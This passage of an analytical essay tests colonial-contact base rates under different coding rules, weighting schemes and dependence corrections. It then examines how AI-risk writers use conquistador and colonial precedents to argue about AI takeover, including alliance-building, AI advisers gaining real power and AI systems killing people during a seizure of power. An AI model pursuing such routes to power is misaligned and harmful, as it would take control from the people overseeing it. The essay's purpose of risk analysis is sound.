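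The population used for the Mexica is that of central Mexico, much of which paid them tribute. Twenty million is a common estimate, but the atlas that Book and Sword quotes cites estimates for Mexico of no more than 5 million (Rosenblat) and more than 30 million (Cook and Borah). History Reclaimed, an opinion site critical of the high estimates, gives Borah and Cook's figure as at least 25 million. The other populations are round numbers based on common historical estimates, and those for south-eastern Australia, Hawaiʻi and Ethiopia could easily be wrong by half.

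The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, are a confederacy of nations whose homeland is in what is now New York State. In 1914 a council of hereditary chiefs still ran local affairs on their largest reserve in Canada, and the confederacy had never accepted Canadian or American sovereignty. The table codes them as not self-governing because Canada had the final say and replaced the council with an elected one in 1924.

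South-eastern Australia was home to many peoples. Some of their communities ended, while others, such as the Wiradjuri, survive and are teaching their languages again. In Mexico and Chile, the "in power" entries depend on whether people of mixed descent count as native. The Asante share power in Ghana with many other peoples, and their king is not sovereign.

### Rates under each rule

| Rule | Cases that meet it | Range if disputed entries change | Rate weighted by population |
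|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governing in 1914 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 25% to 33% | 47% |
| Native descendants in power in 2026 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 33% to 58% | 79% |
| Most children learn the language | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42% | 79% |
| At least some children learn the language | 10 of 12 (83%) | 83% to 92% | Over 99% |
| People surviving | 11 of 12 (92%) | 83% to 100% | Over 99% |
| Territory in an independent state in 2026 | 12 of 12 (100%) | 83% to 100% | 100% |

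Only Ethiopia, Siam and Japan get a favourable result under every rule. The results for the other nine cases depend on the rule. Bengal and Asante fail only the 1914 test. The Mexica, Mapuche, Haudenosaunee, Māori and Hawaiians survive as peoples, and some of their children speak the language, but they don't control the state they live in. The peoples of south-eastern Australia pass only the survival and territory tests, and the Taíno pass only the territory test.

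The choice of outcome changes the rate most, from 25% to 100% when every case is weighted equally. The territory rule is a weak test of how a native society fared, since Hawaiʻi passes it by belonging to the country that annexed it. Without that rule, the range is 25% to 92%. The language threshold has the next largest effect. Requiring most children to learn the language, rather than some, lowers the rate from 83% to 42%. Population weighting changes a rate by up to 37 percentage points, and the disputed entries change one by up to 25.

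Dates matter less here than in Becker's list of former colonies, where the share under European rule fell from 74% in 1914 to zero today. Only Bengal and Asante are coded differently if the test is whether native descendants hold power in 2026 rather than whether the society governed itself in 1914. In the seven cases from the Americas, Australia and the Pacific, settlers or people of mixed descent hold power, so later independence did not restore native rule. Moving the 1914 cutoff back to 1850 would matter more. The Mapuche, Hawaiʻi and Asante also governed themselves then, and counting them would raise the rate of self-government to 50%.

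Some losses do not appear under any of these rules. A famine in Bengal in 1769–70, under East India Company rule, may have killed several million people, more than the combined starting populations of the seven smallest societies in the table. Bengal still passes every test except self-government in 1914.

### Weighting by population

To calculate a weighted rate, give each case a value *y* of 1 if it meets the rule and 0 if it doesn't, multiply by its population *w*, and divide the sum by the total population:

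weighted rate = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*

Under the 1914 rule, Ethiopia, Siam and Japan had 47 million of the 99 million people, or 47%. Bengal, Japan and central Mexico together had 83% of the total, so the other nine societies hardly affect the result. If every Haudenosaunee had died, the weighted survival rate would have fallen by 0.02 percentage points.

This makes the weighted rates fragile. Leaving out Japan lowers the 1914 rate from 47% to 22%. Starting the Japanese case in 1543, when the first Portuguese arrived and Japan had perhaps 12 million people, lowers the rate to 34%. The disputed population of central Mexico also affects a rate for 2026. Cases in which native descendants are in power carry 93% of the weight if central Mexico had 5 million people and 71% if it had 30 million.

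A standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². Here it gives 12 with equal weights and about 4 with population weights, so weighting by population reduces the precision of a sample of twelve to roughly that of a sample of four.

As in the counts of colonial subjects, weighting by population hides the loss of small peoples. Even if Hispaniola had four million people in 1492, as Las Casas wrote, the weighted survival rate would still be 96%.

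### Galton's problem

Giving each case equal weight does not make the cases independent. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study comparing customs across many societies, and the statistician Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have got their customs from the same source. *Parasites and politics* explains Galton's point that such customs are copies of one original, so counting each copy exaggerates the evidence. Researchers now call this Galton's problem.

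Colonial contacts have the same problem. Britain took south-eastern Australia, New Zealand, Bengal and Asante, so a change in British policy or power could affect four of the twelve cases. Smallpox reached Hispaniola in 1518 and Mexico in 1520. Cortés had spent fifteen years in the Spanish Caribbean before he landed in Mexico, and Spanish settlers brought a system of forced labour they had used on the islands.

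The weaker societies learned from earlier cases too. After Britain defeated China in 1842, Japan's government withdrew an order to fire on foreign ships because it feared a war it would lose. Language revival also spread from one case to another. Hawaiian activists opened preschools in the 1980s on the Māori model, so the "some" entries for Māori and Hawaiian are not independent evidence that a society can recover what it has lost.

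Statistical studies of countries often ignore these links. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) reviewed 100 highly cited articles. Only 42% of those on economic development, and 8% of those on cultural values, made any attempt to control for the links. They then simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection. When neighbouring nations strongly resembled each other, ordinary regressions produced a false relationship in up to 77% of the simulations, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

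Connections between cases can also make their outcomes differ. Britain, which had taken Burma, and France, which had taken much of Indochina, both found it useful to leave Siam between them. After a parliamentary committee in 1837 condemned the treatment of native peoples in Australia and other colonies, British officials sought a treaty with the Māori. The usual correction for Galton's problem assumes that connected cases resemble each other, so it would miss these influences.

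### The effective number of cases

That correction comes from survey research and is common in medicine. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains it for animals kept in herds. If one infection spreads through a whole herd, testing fifty of its cows reveals little more than testing one. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision:

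effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *m* is the number in each cluster. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines the intracluster correlation *ρ* as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters rather than within them. If *ρ* is zero, clustering has no effect, and if it is one, every case in a cluster has the same outcome, so each cluster counts as a single case.

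Suppose a historian has 100 contacts in eight equal clusters, one for each colonial power, so *m* is 12.5. With *ρ* = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 11.5 × 0.5 = 6.75. The 100 contacts are then equivalent to about 15 independent cases (100/6.75).

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Claessens and colleagues treat 50% of shared variation between nations as moderate and 80% as strong, and they found both levels in survey data on cultural values. Their measure covers present-day values and wealth, so it is only a rough guide to colonial outcomes.

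The value of *ρ* depends on which outcome is counted. The twelve cases can be divided into one cluster for Africa and Asia and another for the Americas, Australia and the Pacific. Native descendants are in power in all five cases in the first cluster and in none of the seven in the second, so *ρ* is one and the twelve cases carry about as much information as two independent ones. For the survival of peoples, the clusters differ only because of the Taíno, and *ρ* is close to zero.

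Real clusters also differ in size. Britain accounts for about 42% of the pairings in COLDAT, France for 21% and Spain for 16%. If the 100 contacts fall into clusters of 40, 20 and 15, plus five clusters of five, the version of the formula that Stevenson gives for unequal clusters lowers the effective sample from 15 to about eight.

Another approach is to choose cases that are only distantly related. Anthropologists compiled the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample of 186 cultures for this purpose, although some dependence remains among them. Researchers can also treat whole regions as cases, but this leaves only six to ten data points, too few for reliable correlations, according to *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress*. Historians of colonial contact face the same trade-off between the number of cases and their independence.

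### An interval around the rate

A smaller effective sample means a wider range of uncertainty. One way to calculate that range starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a distribution that describes what an analyst assumes about the true rate before seeing any cases. The prior counts as half a case with the outcome and half a case without it. If *k* of *n* cases have the outcome, the updated distribution is Beta(*k* + 0.5, *n* − *k* + 0.5), and the range is the middle 95% of that distribution.

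This prior is also called the Jeffreys prior. *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that it gives consistent answers however the analyst expresses the rate, for example as a probability or as odds. The statisticians Brown, Cai and DasGupta found that the interval it produces performs much better in small samples than the usual textbook interval. If none of 15 cases has the outcome, the textbook formula gives an interval from zero to zero, as if the outcome were impossible, while the Jeffreys interval runs from zero to 15%.

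The next table assumes that 20% of the 100 contacts ended in a given outcome, such as the destruction of a people, and that the eight clusters are equal in size. The effective sample size is rounded to a whole number.

| Correlation within clusters (*ρ*) | Effective number of cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13% to 29% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 9% to 37% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 6% to 44% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4% to 50% |

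With *ρ* = 0.5, the interval is more than twice as wide as for independent cases. An argument that requires a true rate above 10% would seem well supported with 100 independent contacts but not with 15.

Freitas-Groff used the same prior for inventions that might once have seemed capable of causing human extinction. None has done so, and after *N* inventions the average estimate is 1/(2 + 2*N*), or 4.5% for ten inventions. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that this figure depends heavily on the prior, as estimates do when an outcome has never occurred.

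This kind of interval also leaves out uncertainty about which coding rules to use. If the twelve contacts were a random and independent sample, the interval would be 8% to 53% for self-government in 1914 and 67% to 99% for the survival of peoples. The two intervals don't overlap because they describe different outcomes, and more cases would narrow them but not make them overlap.

### Reporting every defensible rule

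The 25% and the 92% are both correct, so a writer can make the colonial record look bleak by citing the first or hopeful by citing the second. Readers who see only one figure can't tell how much it depends on the writer's choices.

Psychologists face a similar problem, because they can turn the same raw data into many datasets, depending on whom they exclude and how they group the answers. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed a multiverse analysis, in which researchers calculate and report the result for every reasonable combination of these choices. For the twelve contacts, combining the five rules other than territory with two ways of weighting and two ways of settling the disputed entries gives 20 results, ranging from 25% to 100%.

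Showing convenient and inconvenient figures side by side protects readers and shows which coding choices matter. Recoding the Haudenosaunee hardly changes the weighted rate for 1914, so readers can use that rate without settling the dispute over how to code them. Counting mixed-descent majorities as native raises the weighted rate for native descendants in power from 79% to 99%, so anyone who cites that rate has to defend a position on whether mestizos count as native.

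Only defensible rules belong in the table. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) call a procedure defensible if it could pass peer review as the only one used. They apply this test to whole combinations of choices, because choices that are reasonable separately may not be reasonable together. For example, weighting peoples by their present population is reasonable for a count of who governs people alive today. But combined with the survival rule, it gives every vanished people a weight of zero, so the survival rate is always 100%.

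Short and colleagues also distinguish defensible choices from interchangeable ones. Two estimates of Mexico's population in 1519 are interchangeable because they are estimates of the same quantity, and a range across them reflects real uncertainty. Self-government and the survival of a people are separate outcomes, and an average of their rates would measure neither. A table should therefore report each outcome separately and vary the other choices within each one.

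The table can still mislead if its author controls what goes into it. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can add or omit options selectively, and suggests asking a wider group of people to propose them. For example, someone could include five loose definitions of survival and then point out that most of the results are high. The choice of cases can be abused in the same way. Dropping Ethiopia, Siam and Japan lowers the 1914 rate to zero, from 25% with equal weights or 47% weighted by population. It would be fairer if people who expect high rates and people who expect low rates agreed on the cases and the rules before anyone calculated a result.

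## How arguments about AI use the colonial record

Writers on AI risk use colonial contact for two purposes. Some cite a few famous conquests to argue that a small but more capable group can take power from a much larger one. Others ask what happened to the conquered peoples afterwards and whether humans could expect similar treatment from AI.

### Small forces and large empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo retold three conquests from the early sixteenth century. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese, set out in 1506 to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the ocean's main ports. According to Kokotajlo, he had succeeded by 1513.

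Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even with very few resources, only modestly better technology and diplomacy, and little knowledge of the place. The conquerors can even fight each other, as when Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him and Pizarro's followers fought a civil war. Kokotajlo accepted that three cases prove nothing about AI, but thought they made a takeover by a small AI less implausible than many people assumed.

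In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given four months later, Kokotajlo argued that conquerors don't have to defeat everyone at once. They persuade some people to obey them, beat a rival, and use their new allies in the next battle. About 98% of Cortés's army was native. The AI equivalent would be a human faction that wins with the help of AI advisers and then finds that the advisers hold the real power. Kokotajlo was responding to the view that an AI that starts in a laboratory with little money would need almost godlike powers, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

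Historians broadly agree that native allies were essential, which weakens the claim that 500 men defeated an empire of millions. A coalition of native states defeated the Mexica, and the Spaniards then took control of it. The case is therefore better evidence that an outsider can exploit a divided society than that a tiny force can overpower a united one.

### Disease and the choice of cases

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that disease, more than technology or cunning, destroyed the American empires. Smallpox had probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and Pizarro exploited the civil war that followed over the succession. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had more immunity to Old World diseases and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century. If epidemics decided the outcome in the Americas,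 the lesson for AI is about engineered pandemics rather than small advantages in strategy.

Kokotajlo replied that epidemics had played no part in Afonso's victories. He also argued that if disease killed nine-tenths of a population, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one, so its victory would remain surprising. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps much less than 10% of its power, because its command structure and coordination also collapse.

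The order of events in Mexico partly supports each of them. Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and allied with Tlaxcala before smallpox struck the region in 1520. But the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan that summer, and Cortés took the city only after the epidemic. Afonso's campaigns don't settle the matter, because he captured ports rather than empires. Where no epidemic had weakened the local population, Europeans often held the coast for centuries without controlling the interior.

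Bengal is a better example for Kokotajlo. In 1757 the East India Company gained the upper hand in this province of some 30 million people with an army of about 3,000, most of them Indian. No comparable epidemic had helped the Company, but the ruler's commander, Mir Jafar, had agreed to betray him.

Kokotajlo first responded to the criticism by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the caveat after reading three histories. Before reading a 1,400-page nineteenth-century account of the conquests, he had invited readers to record their predictions in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, so that they would be less tempted to fit the facts to their existing beliefs. This was a sensible precaution, but the book is a weak test of Barnett's objection because historians then gave epidemics much less weight. Kokotajlo was probably wrong to drop the caveat, since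 Mexico, Peru and Bengal were all badly divided when the Europeans began their conquests, whether or not disease was the cause.

Kokotajlo also anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked successes. He argued that three such conquerors from one small part of Europe, within a few decades, could hardly be a coincidence. He had known of only two when he began writing, guessed that there would be others, and found Afonso. He added that the conquistadors did not have a long list of failures. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he estimated that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died.

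Several of the failures were serious attempts at conquest. Juan Ponce de León received a fatal wound in Florida in 1521. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland there in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto died in 1542 during another failed expedition. Diego de Almagro turned back from Chile, and Francisco de Montejo's first invasion of Yucatán failed. Afonso himself failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513.

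If each expedition is a case, the success rate on the American mainland is two in seven, because Cortés and Pizarro succeeded and five others failed. If each large empire is a case, the rate is two in two, because both fell. Neither figure comes from a complete list. The failures do not refute Kokotajlo's main claim, which is only that such conquests are possible, but they would be important evidence against a claim that small forces usually win.

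Warnings about superintelligence now draw on a wider range of conquests. Australia is used as an example of newcomers who take over land and institutions while treating the inhabitants' wishes as irrelevant. The East India Company shows how a trader can gradually become a ruler. A Ming general let a Manchu army through the Great Wall to help fight rebels, and the Manchus stayed to rule China. These examples are useful for describing different routes to power, but they can't show how often takeovers succeed, because the newcomers won every time. The results for the conquered also differed greatly. Indians now govern India, while Aboriginal people are about 4% of Australia's population.

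### When a conquest is complete

The discussion of *predictions questions about conquistadors* also included a dispute about dates. One commenter denied that Cortés and Pizarro had conquered the Americas, and argued that the events of the 1500s look like the conquest of the world only to someone who knows what happened in the 1800s. In this commenter's view, the two men used local allies to bring down two fairly new and very unpopular empires, while most people in the region remained outside Spanish control. The Maya were more fragmented and held out better. Even in 1800, no single power controlled most of the Americas. China and the Ottoman Empire were still major powers then, and Europeans in Africa mostly depended on the goodwill of local rulers.

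Kokotajlo answered that if the Spaniards had not conquered the Aztecs, then Alexander had not conquered Persia. He also proposed a different test, under which a people is conquered once it no longer has a realistic chance of expelling the invader before too many bad things happen, even if the harm takes another century to arrive. He asked readers to imagine someone in the Americas in 1492 who hears of strangers from across the sea, and to consider whether there would be decades to copy their weapons and unite against them or whether events would move too fast. He thought events did move too fast, but conceded that the Spaniards might have stayed partly because too few people wanted them gone.

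On this test, humans would lose to AI when they could no longer remove it from power, which might be long before daily life changed much. For anyone planning a response, this date is more useful than that of the last battle. It would also shorten many of the periods of self-rule historians record. Manco Inca besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536 and gave up the next year. If that was the last realistic chance to expel them, the conquest of the Inca took five years from 1532, or 40 if it ended with the fall of Vilcabamba. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk dated Mexico's last native rebellion against European control to 1933, which would put the end of that conquest more than four centuries after Cortés landed.

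People can identify the last realistic chance only in hindsight, and even then they are sometimes wrong. Algerians seemed to have lost theirs by 1950, but the French left in 1962. If that means Algeria was never fully conquered, the test misses more than a century of foreign rule. Kokotajlo's condition about harm helps, because independence came too late for the people who had died or lost their land. But applying it requires judging how much harm is too much.

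### Reference classes for extinction and control

Freitas-Groff took a more statistical approach, collecting separate base rates for human extinction and for the share of humanity's available resources that superhuman AI would control. The table gives the weighted averages for the first fifty years after such an AI arrives.

| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
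| Other proposed extinction threats | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – |

The 31% is puzzling because none of the seven figures listed for that period is below 52%. Unlike the other figures in its column, the 14% is the chance that a major invention transforms the world. Freitas-Groff described the whole exercise as rough and gave most weight to the arrival of a more capable species.

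Across all the classes, the starting estimates for AI control of resources ranged from 5% to 60%, with an average of about 16% to 26%. The average for extinction was about 0.03% to 4%. Freitas-Groff expected the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity, to fall between the two. But AI control of resources need not be a disaster, since people might still decide how the AI uses them.

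Colonial contact is not one of these reference classes. Freitas-Groff considered including the disappearance of indigenous peoples, and cited a projection that 90% of minority languages would die out. He left it out because much of this disappearance is absorption or assimilation, which is not like extinction. That is a good reason not to use language loss to estimate extinction, but it does not apply to the peoples whose communities did end. It also does not justify leaving colonial contact out of the estimates of control, since many absorbed peoples had lost control of their land and government.

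Including the colonial record would probably raise both estimates. Roughly one people in ten was destroyed, which is well above the average estimate for extinction. By 1914, 96% of West African states had lost their independence, which is far above the whole range of estimates for control, although losing a government is not the same as losing a share of resources. Both figures would need to be adjusted downwards, because they describe contacts in which a stronger society had already chosen to expand, and nobody knows whether an AI would do the same.

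By Freitas-Groff's figures, humans wiped out 62% to 80% of large animal species in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. He treats the difference as an analogy for fast and slow AI development. In the colonial record, the peoples with the least previous exposure to the newcomers' diseases often suffered the heaviest losses. Both patterns suggest that time to adapt matters, although immunity to disease has no obvious equivalent in dealings with AI.

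### Matching the count to the question

No single colonial base rate fits every question about AI. The table below pairs some common questions with the closest historical count for each.

| Question about AI | Closest count | When to read off the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will humanity die out? | Peoples destroyed | As late as possible |
| Will humans lose control of their affairs? | Polities that lost self-government | Soon after one side gains a large advantage |
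| Could humans regain control? | Conquered societies that govern themselves again | As late as possible |
| Will human cultures last? | Languages that children still learn | Several generations after contact |

Using the wrong row can make the record look far more reassuring or alarming than it should. Nearly every large former colony became independent, which shows that foreign rule often ended, but not how easily it began. The 84% figure for land is a poor measure of extinction because it counts India and the United States in the same way.

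An early cutoff is better for measuring loss of control because a late one can miss losses that were later reversed. For example, a count that looks only at Ghana's independence in 1957 would miss Asante's loss of control over its affairs in 1900. Extinction needs a late cutoff because some peoples survived conquest but died out generations later.

Anyone counting recoveries must also specify who recovered, because settlers' independence did not restore native rule. The equivalent for AI would be one group of AI systems breaking free from another and continuing to rule over people. That would count as a success if recoveries were measured by the number of independent countries.

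Even the right count may be a poor guide to recovery, because an AI system might never face the wars, costs and outside pressure that weakened the colonial empires. But such a system could be easier to remove than an empire if it depended on a few data centres that people still controlled.

### Humanity as a single case

Each past contact involved only a minority of humanity. When the Taíno community ended, other peoples in the Caribbean and on the mainland survived. A superhuman AI could affect everyone at once, so the rate at which separate peoples died out does not necessarily equal the chance that humanity would.

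Suppose each people has an 11% chance of destruction. If humanity consisted of eight groups with independent fates, which is closer to a world of separate local disasters, the chance of losing all eight would be 0.11⁸, or about two in 100 million. If one event decided the fate of them all, the chance would be 11%. A takeover by one AI system with worldwide reach is closer to this second case.

Humanity's size makes complete destruction harder. Even a loss of 99.2%, the lower of the earlier figures for Hispaniola, would leave about 65 million of today's more than eight billion people. They might suffer terribly and never regain control, but humanity would not be extinct. Humanity also has no neighbours to absorb its survivors, which is one way a people could end as a community while some of its members were still alive.

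For the same reason, nobody would be outside the contact to pressure the rulers, as the superpowers pressured the European empires, or to learn from the defeat, as Japan learned from China's. People could still learn beforehand from smaller failures of AI systems, if those failures were an accurate warning.

No past empire ruled the whole world. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk suggested that large premodern empires tended to reach about 60 million people and that bigger ones soon split apart. That limit is too low, since Qing China ruled well over 100 million people for generations, but distance and disputes over succession made large empires hard to hold together. Copies of an AI system could communicate much faster than a governor and a distant king, although copies with different tasks or owners might still conflict.

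### Differences between AI and a colonial power

Colonisers and the colonised shared the same biology, which made epidemics possible. An AI carries no germs, although a hostile system could help make a pathogen that would not affect it. Shared biology also meant that colonisers needed breathable air, fresh water and farmland, so they had reasons to keep the land habitable for humans, even though they destroyed many landscapes. An AI might not compete with people for food, but it would have no bodily need to preserve the conditions that people live in.

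Conquerors and conquered could also have children together. Humans and AI have no natural equivalent, so assimilation in this sense is unlikely. In the colonial record, it was one way that descendants survived, but also one way that peoples disappeared without mass killing. Anyone applying the record to AI therefore cannot simply add the share of cases that ended in assimilation to either survival or destruction.

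Some people argue that conquered peoples usually survived because their labour was useful, and that humans would lose this protection once machines could do all the work. Wolfe's contrast between land and labour gives the argument some support, but the deaths in the Congo show that demand for labour did not reliably protect people. Weak demand for labour did not always lead to destruction either, since many Aboriginal peoples in Australia survived despite terrible losses.

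At first, an AI would need people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. If robots later did this work, the AI would need another reason to keep people alive. Some researchers think a very weak preference for doing so could be enough, because feeding and housing humanity would use almost none of the resources available to an AI with access to space. Others reply that an AI might kill people while seizing power, before it had those resources, because people could still fight back. Colonial history gives this second concern some support, since British officials who wanted to protect Aboriginal people often failed to restrain settlers on the frontier.

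Rivalry between colonisers sometimes protected a weaker state, as in Siam, but in Africa the rivals agreed on how to divide territory. Competing AI systems could similarly let humans bargain, but only while the systems needed human support and could not make a better deal with each other. Kokotajlo expected AI systems to coordinate well enough to win even while competing fiercely, as the conquistadors had done.

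The largest difference between AI and colonial contact may be that the weaker party is building the stronger one. AI developers can train and test a system before deciding what it may control, while no colonised people could shape or test Europeans before they landed. This is a strong reason to think humans have better odds than colonised peoples had, provided developers use these powers well and the tests work. But people may also give AI systems access to their governments, armies and power grids, whereas European invaders had to gain comparable access by force or diplomacy.

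Some critics of takeover scenarios therefore prefer to compare AI with slaves, whose revolts nearly always failed, with Haiti as the main exception. Slave soldiers had a very different record. In 1250 the Mamluks of Egypt, whom the sultans had bought and trained as soldiers, killed the sultan and took power, and their successors ruled until 1517. The records differ partly because the soldiers already had weapons and access to the ruler, so the better comparison for an AI system depends on what people have allowed it to control.
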